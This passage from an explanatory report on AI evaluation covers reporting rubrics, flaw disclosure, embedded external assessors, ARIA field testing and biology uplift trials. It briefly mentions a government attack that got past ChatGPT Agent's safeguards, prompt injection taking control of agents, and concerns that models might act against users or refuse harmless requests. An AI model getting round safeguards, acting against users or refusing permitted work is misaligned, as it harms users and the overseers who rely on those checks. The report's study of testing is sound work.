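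| Domain | Criteria | What the report must state |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat model, what score would show that the model has or lacks the capability, and a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The exact version, the active safeguards, and how testers got the model to do its best |
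| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, margins of error, number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no human comparison |
| Results interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, disagreements, expected progress, and the time staff had to consider the results before release |

A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting the stated minimum, and otherwise nothing. Some criteria are alternatives, so only 22 or 23 apply to a test with one kind of grader. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report adequate for outside scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies. This is strict but sensible, because a report with 22 points out of 23 might have lost a point by not naming the model version.

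The score measures how well a company describes its test, not how good the test was. A company could get full marks for describing a badly flawed test, and readers could then see the flaws. McCaslin and colleagues tried the rubric on several published reports to improve its wording, and five people scored two of those reports to check consistency. The scorecard they print is a stylised example, so it doesn't show how well companies report.

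STREAM's first version is not enough for red-teaming or human uplift studies, though McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to apply to both. An appendix gives preliminary guidance on reporting uplift studies. A red team that uses the criteria should also report the number of attempts at each goal and the testers' skills, and it must report fixes and retests, which none of the 28 criteria covers.

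### From report to fix

Software companies have a standard process for handling security flaws that outsiders find. ISO/IEC 29147, an International Standard on vulnerability disclosure, covers how a company should receive a report, communicate with the finder and publish an advisory about the remedy. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how staff inside the company confirm the flaw, judge how urgent it is (triage), then develop and test a fix.

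OpenAI's policy for software flaws follows this pattern. The company aims to acknowledge a report within three business days, and asks the finder not to publicise the details while it works on a fix. This process can also be quick for AI products. In 2025 CAISI, NIST's centre for testing AI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent and built an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of the company's account. The fix was probably to the software around the model, since retraining takes longer.

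Flaws in a model's behaviour are hard to confirm by the usual method of reproducing them. If an attack works 5% of the time, an engineer who tries it ten times will probably not see it work and may close the report as unconfirmed. The person reporting the flaw should therefore say how many tries the attack took.

One attack may also work on several companies' models. Software has a similar problem when many products share a faulty component, and ISO and IEC have published a technical report, TR 5895, on coordinating disclosure among several companies. But while a company can check whether its product contains a faulty component, someone has to try a jailbreak on each model to find out whether it works. If one developer publishes the details, attackers can try the attack on the other companies' models.

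Fixing the flaw is the hardest part. Training a model to resist an attack often only lowers the attack's success rate, and it can make the model refuse harmless requests. A developer also can't recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. In ordinary disclosure, the finder stays silent until there is a patch, and many researchers set a deadline, often 90 days, so the company can't stall. If there will never be a complete patch, waiting for one means permanent silence, but publishing everything at the deadline could help attackers. A reasonable compromise is to publish the type of flaw, the affected versions and the failure rate at the deadline, and withhold the exact wording of the attack.

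### Protection for testers and standard flaw reports

Someone who tries to make a chatbot misbehave may be breaking the company's terms of service, and could lose her account or face a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies protect people who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Companies would promise not to sue them (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts for the testing (a technical safe harbour).

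*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, to help with triage. The form would include the system version, the steps to reproduce the flaw and, where relevant, statistical evidence. The paper also calls for disclosure programmes that cover more than security, and for a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer it might concern, since a flaw can affect many models.

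Companies have adopted some of this. In a 2024 version of its bug bounty rules, OpenAI promised safe harbour for vulnerability research that followed its guidelines. SecurityBrief UK reports that OpenAI has since opened a separate public channel for reporting flaws in model behaviour. These include prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or file take control of an agent.

Each company still writes its own rules, so a tester who wants to try one prompt on five companies' models has to read five sets. A company's promise also doesn't bind a prosecutor. A law protecting good-faith testing would be better on both counts if it defined good faith clearly enough for testers to know beforehand whether it covered them.

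### Assessors inside the companies

Testers with ordinary accounts can't examine unreleased models, training data or a company's internal monitoring. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI arranged for outside evaluators to work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-member team from METR. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

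| Assessor | Scope and access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Employee-like access | Anthropic may remove non-public information; METR may disclose that it did | Anthropic has no veto |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; METR sets its priorities within the agreed access | OpenAI may remove confidential information | OpenAI may request a delay |
| Apollo Research | Four agreed questions over four months | The same, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; OpenAI may request a delay |
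| Transluce | Selected models and tests over six weeks; OpenAI decides on requests for more | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | Nothing on internal-only models; OpenAI may request a delay |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training | OpenAI may remove confidential information | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings; OpenAI may request a delay |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports the delays, and Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. These terms give assessors more freedom than OpenAI's earlier contracts. Excerpts from those contracts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) show that assessors had to get written approval before publishing their research.

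OpenAI still has considerable control over what assessors can examine. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers see where the assessment was weak.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research said OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, and that Apollo may be unable to determine whether models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch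 them.

Apollo also works under an unusual rule that it can publish what OpenAI's employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential.

### Confidentiality and independence

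Companies have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, since details of a biological test could help someone make a weapon and details of a training method could help a competitor. But the company usually decides what counts as confidential, and it has an interest in the result.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI speeds up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might well disagree.

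A British House of Commons committee asked about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied in a letter of 4 December, refusing to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information (White, 2026). White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR was at least allowed to say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) went further by reading the unredacted report and assessing the redactions, including their scope and whether the company's stated reasons justified them.

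Under a similar arrangement in STREAM, a developer can leave dangerous details out of the public report if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, that provides a statement about them. Extending this to embedded assessments would let a second group of experts check METR's reading of the evidence without making the evidence public. Transluce's unredacted report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee oversees OpenAI, but it is a poor substitute for a reader with no ties to the company.

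Assessors' financial and career interests can also compromise their independence. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on the findings. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing and facilities. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

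The forum also has a checklist for independent evaluations, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to describe its conditions at OpenAI. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it will be measuring itself against rules it helped to write. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that those rules are too weak because the check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator who, during the evaluation, is offered a job by the company at four times their current salary.

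Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator may soften a report so that the company will invite it back. This seems his most serious objection, because disclosure does little to prevent it. A ban on job offers during an assessment and for a year afterwards would address the imagined case, but evaluators would still depend on companies for access. The remedy would be to have someone other than the company choose the evaluator, or to have the company guarantee access for several years regardless of the findings.

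### Accrediting testers

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, which could make them less dependent on the companies they assess. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about the qualifications and independence evaluators should have. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a poorly designed system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

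In computer security, CREST, an international non-profit body, already accredits penetration-testing companies and certifies individual testers. Buyers should check the scope of any such scheme that mentions AI, because using AI to attack an ordinary network takes different skills from testing a chatbot. A firm that excels at attacking networks with AI might be unable to judge a chatbot's medical advice.

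An accreditor could already check a red team's qualifications, finances and record-keeping, but checking its methods is harder because red-teaming has no agreed method to check against. By contrast, laboratories that test water or blood can seek accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, which requires them to show that their methods are valid and, where possible, to compare their results with those of other laboratories. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming second among the most cost-effective priorities in AI security. The paper discloses that three of its authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and could profit from such specifications.

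Accreditors could test red teams without first agreeing on a method. They could plant twenty faults in a chatbot, give each applicant a week with it, and count the faults each one finds and the false alarms it reports. This would only measure skill at finding the kinds of fault the accreditors had thought of. They would also need new faults for each round, since applicants would soon learn the old ones.

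## Field tests with ordinary users

Red-teamers try to make a chatbot fail, but most people use one to get help. Whether they get it depends on the model's knowledge, what they tell the chatbot, and how they interpret its reply. Tests with prepared prompts leave out the user's part in this, so a model can do very well on them and still be of little use to the public.

### The Oxford study of medical advice

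*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,298 people selected to match the make-up of the UK adult population. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student who gets a crippling headache on a night out. They then named a condition that might explain the symptoms and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

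The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. According to Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), the models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reports that the control group identified a relevant condition 47.0% of the time, so people did better on that measure without the chatbots. The chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing the right action.

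VentureBeat also states that the control group was 76% more likely to identify the right condition. This figure probably comes from an odds ratio, because 47.0% is only about 36% higher than 34.5%.

Some of the loss came from participants leaving out details. One participant with the gallstones scenario mentioned severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was or how often it came. Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. More of the loss came after the models replied. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, but participants put one in their final answers only about half as often. The models often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users struggled to tell which were which.

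Doctors deal with the first problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one. The paper calls the difference between a patient's own account and a well-formed medical question the "preformulation gap". It proposes scoring whether a model asks the key questions first, which a test that supplies all the facts cannot measure.

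The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* points out that participants in the Oxford study were acting out illnesses from a script, so it was not quite a field test. Someone with a real headache knows exactly where it hurts, but may be too frightened or unwell to explain it clearly. The three models tested are also old, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. However, a GP who worked on the study argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that research on newer models suggests the same problems remain. Greater medical knowledge alone would not have helped much, since the models already recognised nearly every condition when they had all the facts. To do better, a newer model would have to ask better questions or give clearer answers.

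Prepared prompts can also make a system look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health cases written by clinicians and reported that it underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes two attempts to replicate this. In the first, more natural messages raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, and making the model choose between options A, B, C and D caused errors in some cases. The paper claims only that the format of a test changes the result, so testers should measure this effect too. It does not conclude that natural conversation solves the problem.

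### Simulated users

Recruiting 1,298 people is expensive, so many developers have a second language model play the user. The Oxford researchers also tried this, telling a model to act as a patient, write short messages in everyday language, and avoid using medical knowledge or inventing symptoms. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with less than 34.5% for real people. A developer who required a 50% success rate before release would have approved the chatbots based on the simulation, even though they fell short of that rate with real people.

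*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports a larger comparison, in which 451 people and 31 simulators worked through 165 customer-service tasks with AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative, all wrote in much the same style and rarely showed realistic frustration or ambiguity, so the agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated users also rated the agents more favourably than people did.

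*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on online-shopping tasks. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. Developers therefore cannot correct the error by subtracting a fixed amount. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a developer who relies on them is most likely to misjudge how well a product serves those groups.

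Simulated users are still useful for finding obvious faults cheaply before real people take part. A team that wants to use them for more than that should also run some of the same tasks with real users and publish both sets of results for each main user group.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA programme is the main attempt at a protocol that combines prepared prompts, red-teaming and ordinary use. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless stand-in for a more serious risk.

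| Scenario | Field testers' task | Red-teamers' task | Stand-in for |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Learn about a series without learning the plot twists | Get the chatbot to reveal a twist or withhold harmless facts | Leaks of private, proprietary or dangerous information |
| Meal Planner | Plan a meal that suits their own diet | Get a recipe with a forbidden ingredient | Harms from personalisation, such as bias |
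| Pathfinder | Plan a trip | Get confident falsehoods, such as a driving route from San Diego to Honolulu | False statements made with confidence |

In the third kind of test, which NIST calls model testing, an engineer typically ran a short script of prompts. The Meal Planner script had eight, including requests for a Fourth of July barbecue that would suit a vegetarian, a person with nut allergies and a person with coeliac disease. Field testers began with a session on any subject they liked. They then did the tasks with their own choice of series, meal or journey, and stopped when they felt they had what they needed. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports using the opinions of 51 red-teamers and 19 field testers.

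Each ARIA scenario had a guardrail, a rule about what the application may tell the user and what it must withhold. NIST (2025) counts both revealing prohibited content and withholding permitted content as violations, so a TV chatbot that refused to discuss any series would fail. This rule is better than counting only leaks, because that chatbot would then pass. Red teams should report wrong refusals alongside successful attacks for the same reason.

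After each scenario, field testers rated the information on six seven-point scales, such as inaccurate to accurate and dissatisfying to satisfying. They also answered seven more questions, including whether they trusted the application, whether it had broken the guardrail, and how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip. Red-teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort it took.

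### What the annotators found

Seven trained annotators also read the conversations and answered set questions about them. They made 1,582 annotations on 508 dialogues, and 964 of these concerned risk. The counts below come from the question about guardrail violations.

| Judgement | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
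| No judgement, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

The violation rate was 29% of the definite judgements before calibration and 18% after it, but these percentages can't show whether calibration made the annotators stricter, more lenient or more accurate, because the totals don't establish that both columns cover the same dialogues. In slides on *The Role of Annotation in ARIA*, Amironesei lists "annotator feedback and calibration" as a step after the first use of the questions, followed by a second reviewer's quality check. This suggests that annotators compared their judgements and refined how they applied the rules, but it doesn't explain how 964 entries became 267. The smaller set might contain one agreed answer for each dialogue, or it might come from a selection of dialogues that had fewer violations to begin with.

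Annotators who reached the guardrail question could not answer it in 111 cases (15%). Depending on the correct answers in those cases, the violation rate before calibration could be from 25% to 40%. These figures are not estimates of how often ordinary users would encounter a violation, because the dialogues include red-teamers' attempts to cause one.

### How the scores add up

NIST combines the annotations and questionnaires in the Contextual Robustness Index, or CoRIx. It converts every answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and then summarises the answers in a tree of stages. The pilot scored only the risk that an application would not be valid and reliable or, roughly, that it would fail to do its job or do it inconsistently. The published scores for three of the applications are below.

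| Test and source of the scores | A: travel | B: TV | C: meals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing, annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming, annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
| Red-teaming, testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Field testing, annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Field testing, users | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Greenberg and colleagues give the rule for combining them. Within each type of test, CoRIx averages the annotators' score and the testers' score. The overall score is then the highest of the three results. For Application C this gives:

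red-teaming: (3.74 + 3.05) ÷ 2 = 3.39

field testing: (3.56 + 2.03) ÷ 2 = 2.80

overall: the highest of 6.30, 3.39 and 2.80 = 6.30

A plain average of the three types of test would have been 4.16. Taking the highest result is more cautious, because good results in the other types of test can't offset a bad one. But it means the overall score for Application C includes nothing from the people who used it. Any field-testing result below 6.30 would have left the total unchanged.

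The rule also turns chance errors into higher scores. If an application's true score were 4 on all three types of test, and each measurement had a typical error of 1 point, the highest of the three would average about 4.8. Small samples make this worse, and Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores for Application C came from small samples. Some of the eight scripted prompts would also make little sense if the engineer sent them separately. For example, one asks whether the ingredients should include cheese but doesn't name a dish.

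Application B's field-testing result depended heavily on a less visible choice, the use of the median rather than the mean. Field testers' answers to the five questions that counted scored 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00. CoRIx used the median, 5.00. With the mean, 3.33, the field-testing result would have been 3.46 instead of 4.29, red-teaming would have had the highest result, and the overall score would have dropped to 3.55.

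NIST warns that comparisons between the three applications are not meaningful, because each did a different task. The scores are also reported without margins of error, so the table does not show that the travel planner was safer than the meal planner. It is more useful for finding where one application had trouble, and Greenberg and colleagues present it that way.

### Where users and annotators disagreed

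Field testers saw less risk than the annotators did in the travel and meal planners, but more in the TV chatbot. The meal planner's users scored it 2.03 for inaccuracy, while annotators gave its field-test conversations 5.12 for out-of-date information. Greenberg and colleagues consider whether users missed problems that the annotators spotted. This seems likely in some cases, because a person who asks for a gluten-free recipe may not know which sauces contain wheat. But inaccuracy and out-of-date information are not quite the same thing, so part of the gap may exist because the two groups were asked different questions.

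Users of the TV chatbot reported no spoilers, a score of 0.00, but found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying. Annotators gave the same conversations 3.26 for guardrail violations. The chatbot may have withheld harmless information, which annotators would count as a violation and users would find unhelpful. Alternatively, users who had not seen a series may not have recognised spoilers for it. Averaging the two groups' scores hides this disagreement, which is probably more useful to a developer than the average.

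### What ARIA leaves open

Another team could repeat much of the pilot, because NIST published the scripted prompts, the testers' instructions and the questionnaires. The scoring is less settled, because NIST decided only after testing which questions would count towards the score. This leaves room to choose questions that give a neater result. NIST intends to match questions to the score at the design stage in future, and is also looking at margins of error and at weighting some questions more heavily.

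Someone would need to check whether the pilot's stand-ins predict the serious risks. A chatbot that keeps a television plot secret may not be equally careful with a medical record, and developers train models very differently for the two. The pilot also produced little evidence about effects on people. Only five of the thirteen questions for field testers counted towards the score, and these did not include the questions that come closest to measuring an effect, which asked whether testers trusted the application and would act on its advice. Each session ended when the tester had enough information, so the pilot could not detect harms that build up over months of use.

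The programme is continuing, and NIST's *Search Publications* page lists an *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated 18 September 2026, which covers the elements of an ARIA-style evaluation. ARIA does not certify products. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, later versions will let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept. That would make the scores more useful to each of them, but industries that adapted them differently could no longer compare results.

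### Recruiting people and choosing tasks

Suppose the pharmacy chain has fixed the faults its red team found and now wants to see how customers use the chatbot. It must first decide how many people to recruit. If 3% of customers would run into a certain problem, a test with 19 people has a 56% chance of missing it. With 100 people, the chance falls to about 5%.

A larger sample doesn't guarantee enough people from the groups most at risk. If 5% of the chain's customers have kidney disease, a random sample of 100 will include about five. The chain should recruit extra people with kidney disease and report their results separately. It should also look for customers who seldom use the internet, because an online panel like the one in the Oxford study is likely to miss them.

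The chain must next decide whether people should act out a scenario or ask their own questions. A scenario has an answer that doctors can agree on beforehand, so the chain can measure how often people get it right. Customers' own questions are more realistic and show what they want to know, but a pharmacist then has to judge each conversation without a full medical history. The chain could use scenarios to measure accuracy and a session of free use to find problems that nobody anticipated. In the free session, customers may act on what they read, so a pharmacist should review every conversation the same day and phone anyone who has received dangerous advice. An ethics committee should approve the plan first. According to NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document*, the agency's own research protections office must approve tests with users before anyone enrols.

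The questionnaire should first ask what the person now intends to do. The Oxford researchers asked participants to name a condition and a course of action, and could mark both answers right or wrong. Satisfaction is easier to measure but can mislead, because a chatbot that tells a worried customer there is nothing to worry about may well get excellent ratings. Questions about trust are more informative alongside a measure of accuracy, because customers who trust wrong advice are in more danger than those who doubt it.

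### Rating safety for a particular user

A pharmacist who reads the conversations must also decide who the advice has to be safe for. Ibuprofen is a reasonable suggestion for most adults with a headache, but a bad one for someone with kidney disease.

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much safety ratings change when the judge knows about the user. They collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to general questions about health and money. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium and high vulnerability, based on factors such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. A model judge then rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without a profile and once with one.

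Rated without a user profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"). The same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability, for whom the general rating was, if anything, slightly too low. An average over all users could therefore look fine even though the advice was unsafe for highly vulnerable users.

The researchers then tested whether the problem would go away if users described their circumstances. They added one, three or five facts about the user to each question and collected new answers. The scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile. Adding the facts that professionals thought most relevant made no significant difference compared with adding the facts that people said they would be most likely to mention. On health questions, the two top-five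 lists shared 4.5 facts on average. This seems more encouraging than the Oxford study, where people often left out important information, but Kempermann and colleagues asked people what they would disclose and did not observe what they actually disclosed.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers did not check the model judge against human experts, so the judge errors described earlier could have affected the scores. The judge may also mark an answer down because a profile that mentions debts and illnesses sounds alarming, even when nothing in it makes the advice more dangerous. Testers could check for this by including some profiles with hardships irrelevant to the question. If ratings fell for those too, part of the effect would come from the judge.

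For the pharmacy, the simplest approach is to have pharmacists rate each reply twice, first as advice to an unknown adult and then with the customer's age, illnesses and medicines in front of them. The order matters because pharmacists can't ignore the details once they have read them. Rating every reply for every kind of customer would be impossible, and Kempermann and colleagues suggest giving priority to highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations. The chain could start with replies to customers who take several medicines and ask whether they can stop one.

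## Randomised trials of what AI access lets people do

A human uplift study is a randomised trial that compares people with and without AI access. The pharmacy chain would need one to find out whether its chatbot helps customers choose the right action more often than they would without it. AI developers and governments use these studies mainly to learn whether a model would help someone cause serious harm, but the same design can measure benefits such as faster programming.

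### How the studies work

A computer randomly assigns each participant to a treatment group, which gets the AI, or a control group, which doesn't. People who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than people who don't, so a difference in their results may not be due to the AI. Random assignment spreads these traits roughly evenly if the groups are large enough. The main analysis should count everyone in their assigned group, including people who dropped out or never opened the chatbot, because the people who stay may differ between the groups.

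These trials measure a model's benefit relative to whatever the control group uses, so the same model could look very useful compared with a search engine but useless compared with last year's chatbot.

Researchers also choose an outcome and score it, ideally without knowing which group each participant was in. The effect size is how much that outcome differs between the groups. If 30% of the control group and 45% of the AI group succeed, the difference is 15 percentage points and the risk ratio is 1.5 (45 ÷ 30). The odds ratio is 1.9, because the odds of success rise from 30:70 to 45:55. The odds ratio is always further from 1 than the risk ratio for the same result, and readers often mistake one for the other.

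A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. That rule gives little protection against false positives if they measure many outcomes and report the best one. With five independent outcomes and no real effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant. Pre-registration guards against this by having researchers deposit their main outcome and analysis plan in a registry before they see any results, so readers can check whether they changed either.

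### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, AI models were beating experts on written biology tests. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions about laboratory problems in their own specialties. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use the models' answers to do practical work.

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested this in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave everyone four hours of training in using language models. It then assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. For eight weeks, participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. Without human guidance, they attempted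 five tasks that were safe stand-ins for skills someone would need to misuse biology. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

The pre-registered main outcome was completing all three of the core tasks.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.76 |
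| Grew cells successfully, everyone assigned | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% (51 of 64) | 62.5% (40 of 64) | 0.025 |

AI access made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the results are consistent with AI access cutting the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

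The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five single tasks, but none of these differences was significant when the researchers counted all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Similar numbers in both groups fell short of that attendance, so dropouts probably don't explain the result. But it was one of several secondary results, and the tests were one-sided, meaning they looked only for a benefit from AI. Two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values.

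The AI group also got further before failing. Four of the tasks were divided into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. Participants in the AI group who managed to grow cells did so about six days sooner. After seeing the data, the researchers decided to pool all five tasks, and they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none.

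The chat logs suggest why the effect of AI access wasn't larger. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often got details wrong on a task that required analysing genetic sequences. AI users ordered their first materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because someone learning to handle cells needs to watch it done. Over the weeks, AI users became less confident in the models, while people in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

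The team changed some rules, including the pass mark for one of the core tasks. It lowered that mark after the trial had ended but before anyone analysing the data knew who had been in which group, and it disclosed the change. A trial without a registered plan could have made the same change without readers noticing.

METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says a team of four worked on it for over a year. It compares this with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, and argues that skilled staff are harder to find than money. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new leading models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes trials about twice a year, to check the quicker benchmark tests that companies can run on every model. It acknowledges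 that this works only if a company can tighten the safeguards after release, which it can't do once people have downloaded the model's weights.

### A computer-based study with a much larger effect

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy was about 5% for novices with only the internet and just over 17% for those with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high. The paper reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

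The design was weaker than Active Site's. The researchers did not randomise ten of the 57 participants, who instead alternated between having AI and not having it in a fixed order. Some participants had tested language models before, which probably helped them get more out of the AI. But these weaknesses alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Both results can be right because the studies measured different abilities. A novice at a computer mostly needs to find and combine information, which language models do well. In a laboratory, she also has to do the work by hand, keep cells alive for days and notice when something looks wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

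One of Zhang and colleagues' results supports this explanation. For a set of problems about designing an experiment, the researchers gave everyone the key scientific paper, so the control group no longer had to search for the information. The advantage of having AI then disappeared, with no real difference between the scores of people with AI (53%) and people without it (58%). This result is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set and the models sometimes refused to answer.

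Models alone often outperformed novices using them, as in the Oxford study of medical advice. On one set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI averaged 25%. These studies therefore measure how much help people currently get from a model, which could increase as they become better at using it, even if the model stays the same.

A developer who relied on the computer-based study alone would probably overestimate how close a beginner is to doing dangerous laboratory work. Neither study tested people who already have the practical skills and lack only the knowledge, and a developer who relied on the Active Site study alone might miss how much a model would help them.

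### How many people a trial needs

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect a real effect of a given size. Active Site planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12% and 27%. The actual rates were so low that the trial had only 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 17%.

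For a comparison of two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a common formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = [*a*√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *b*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

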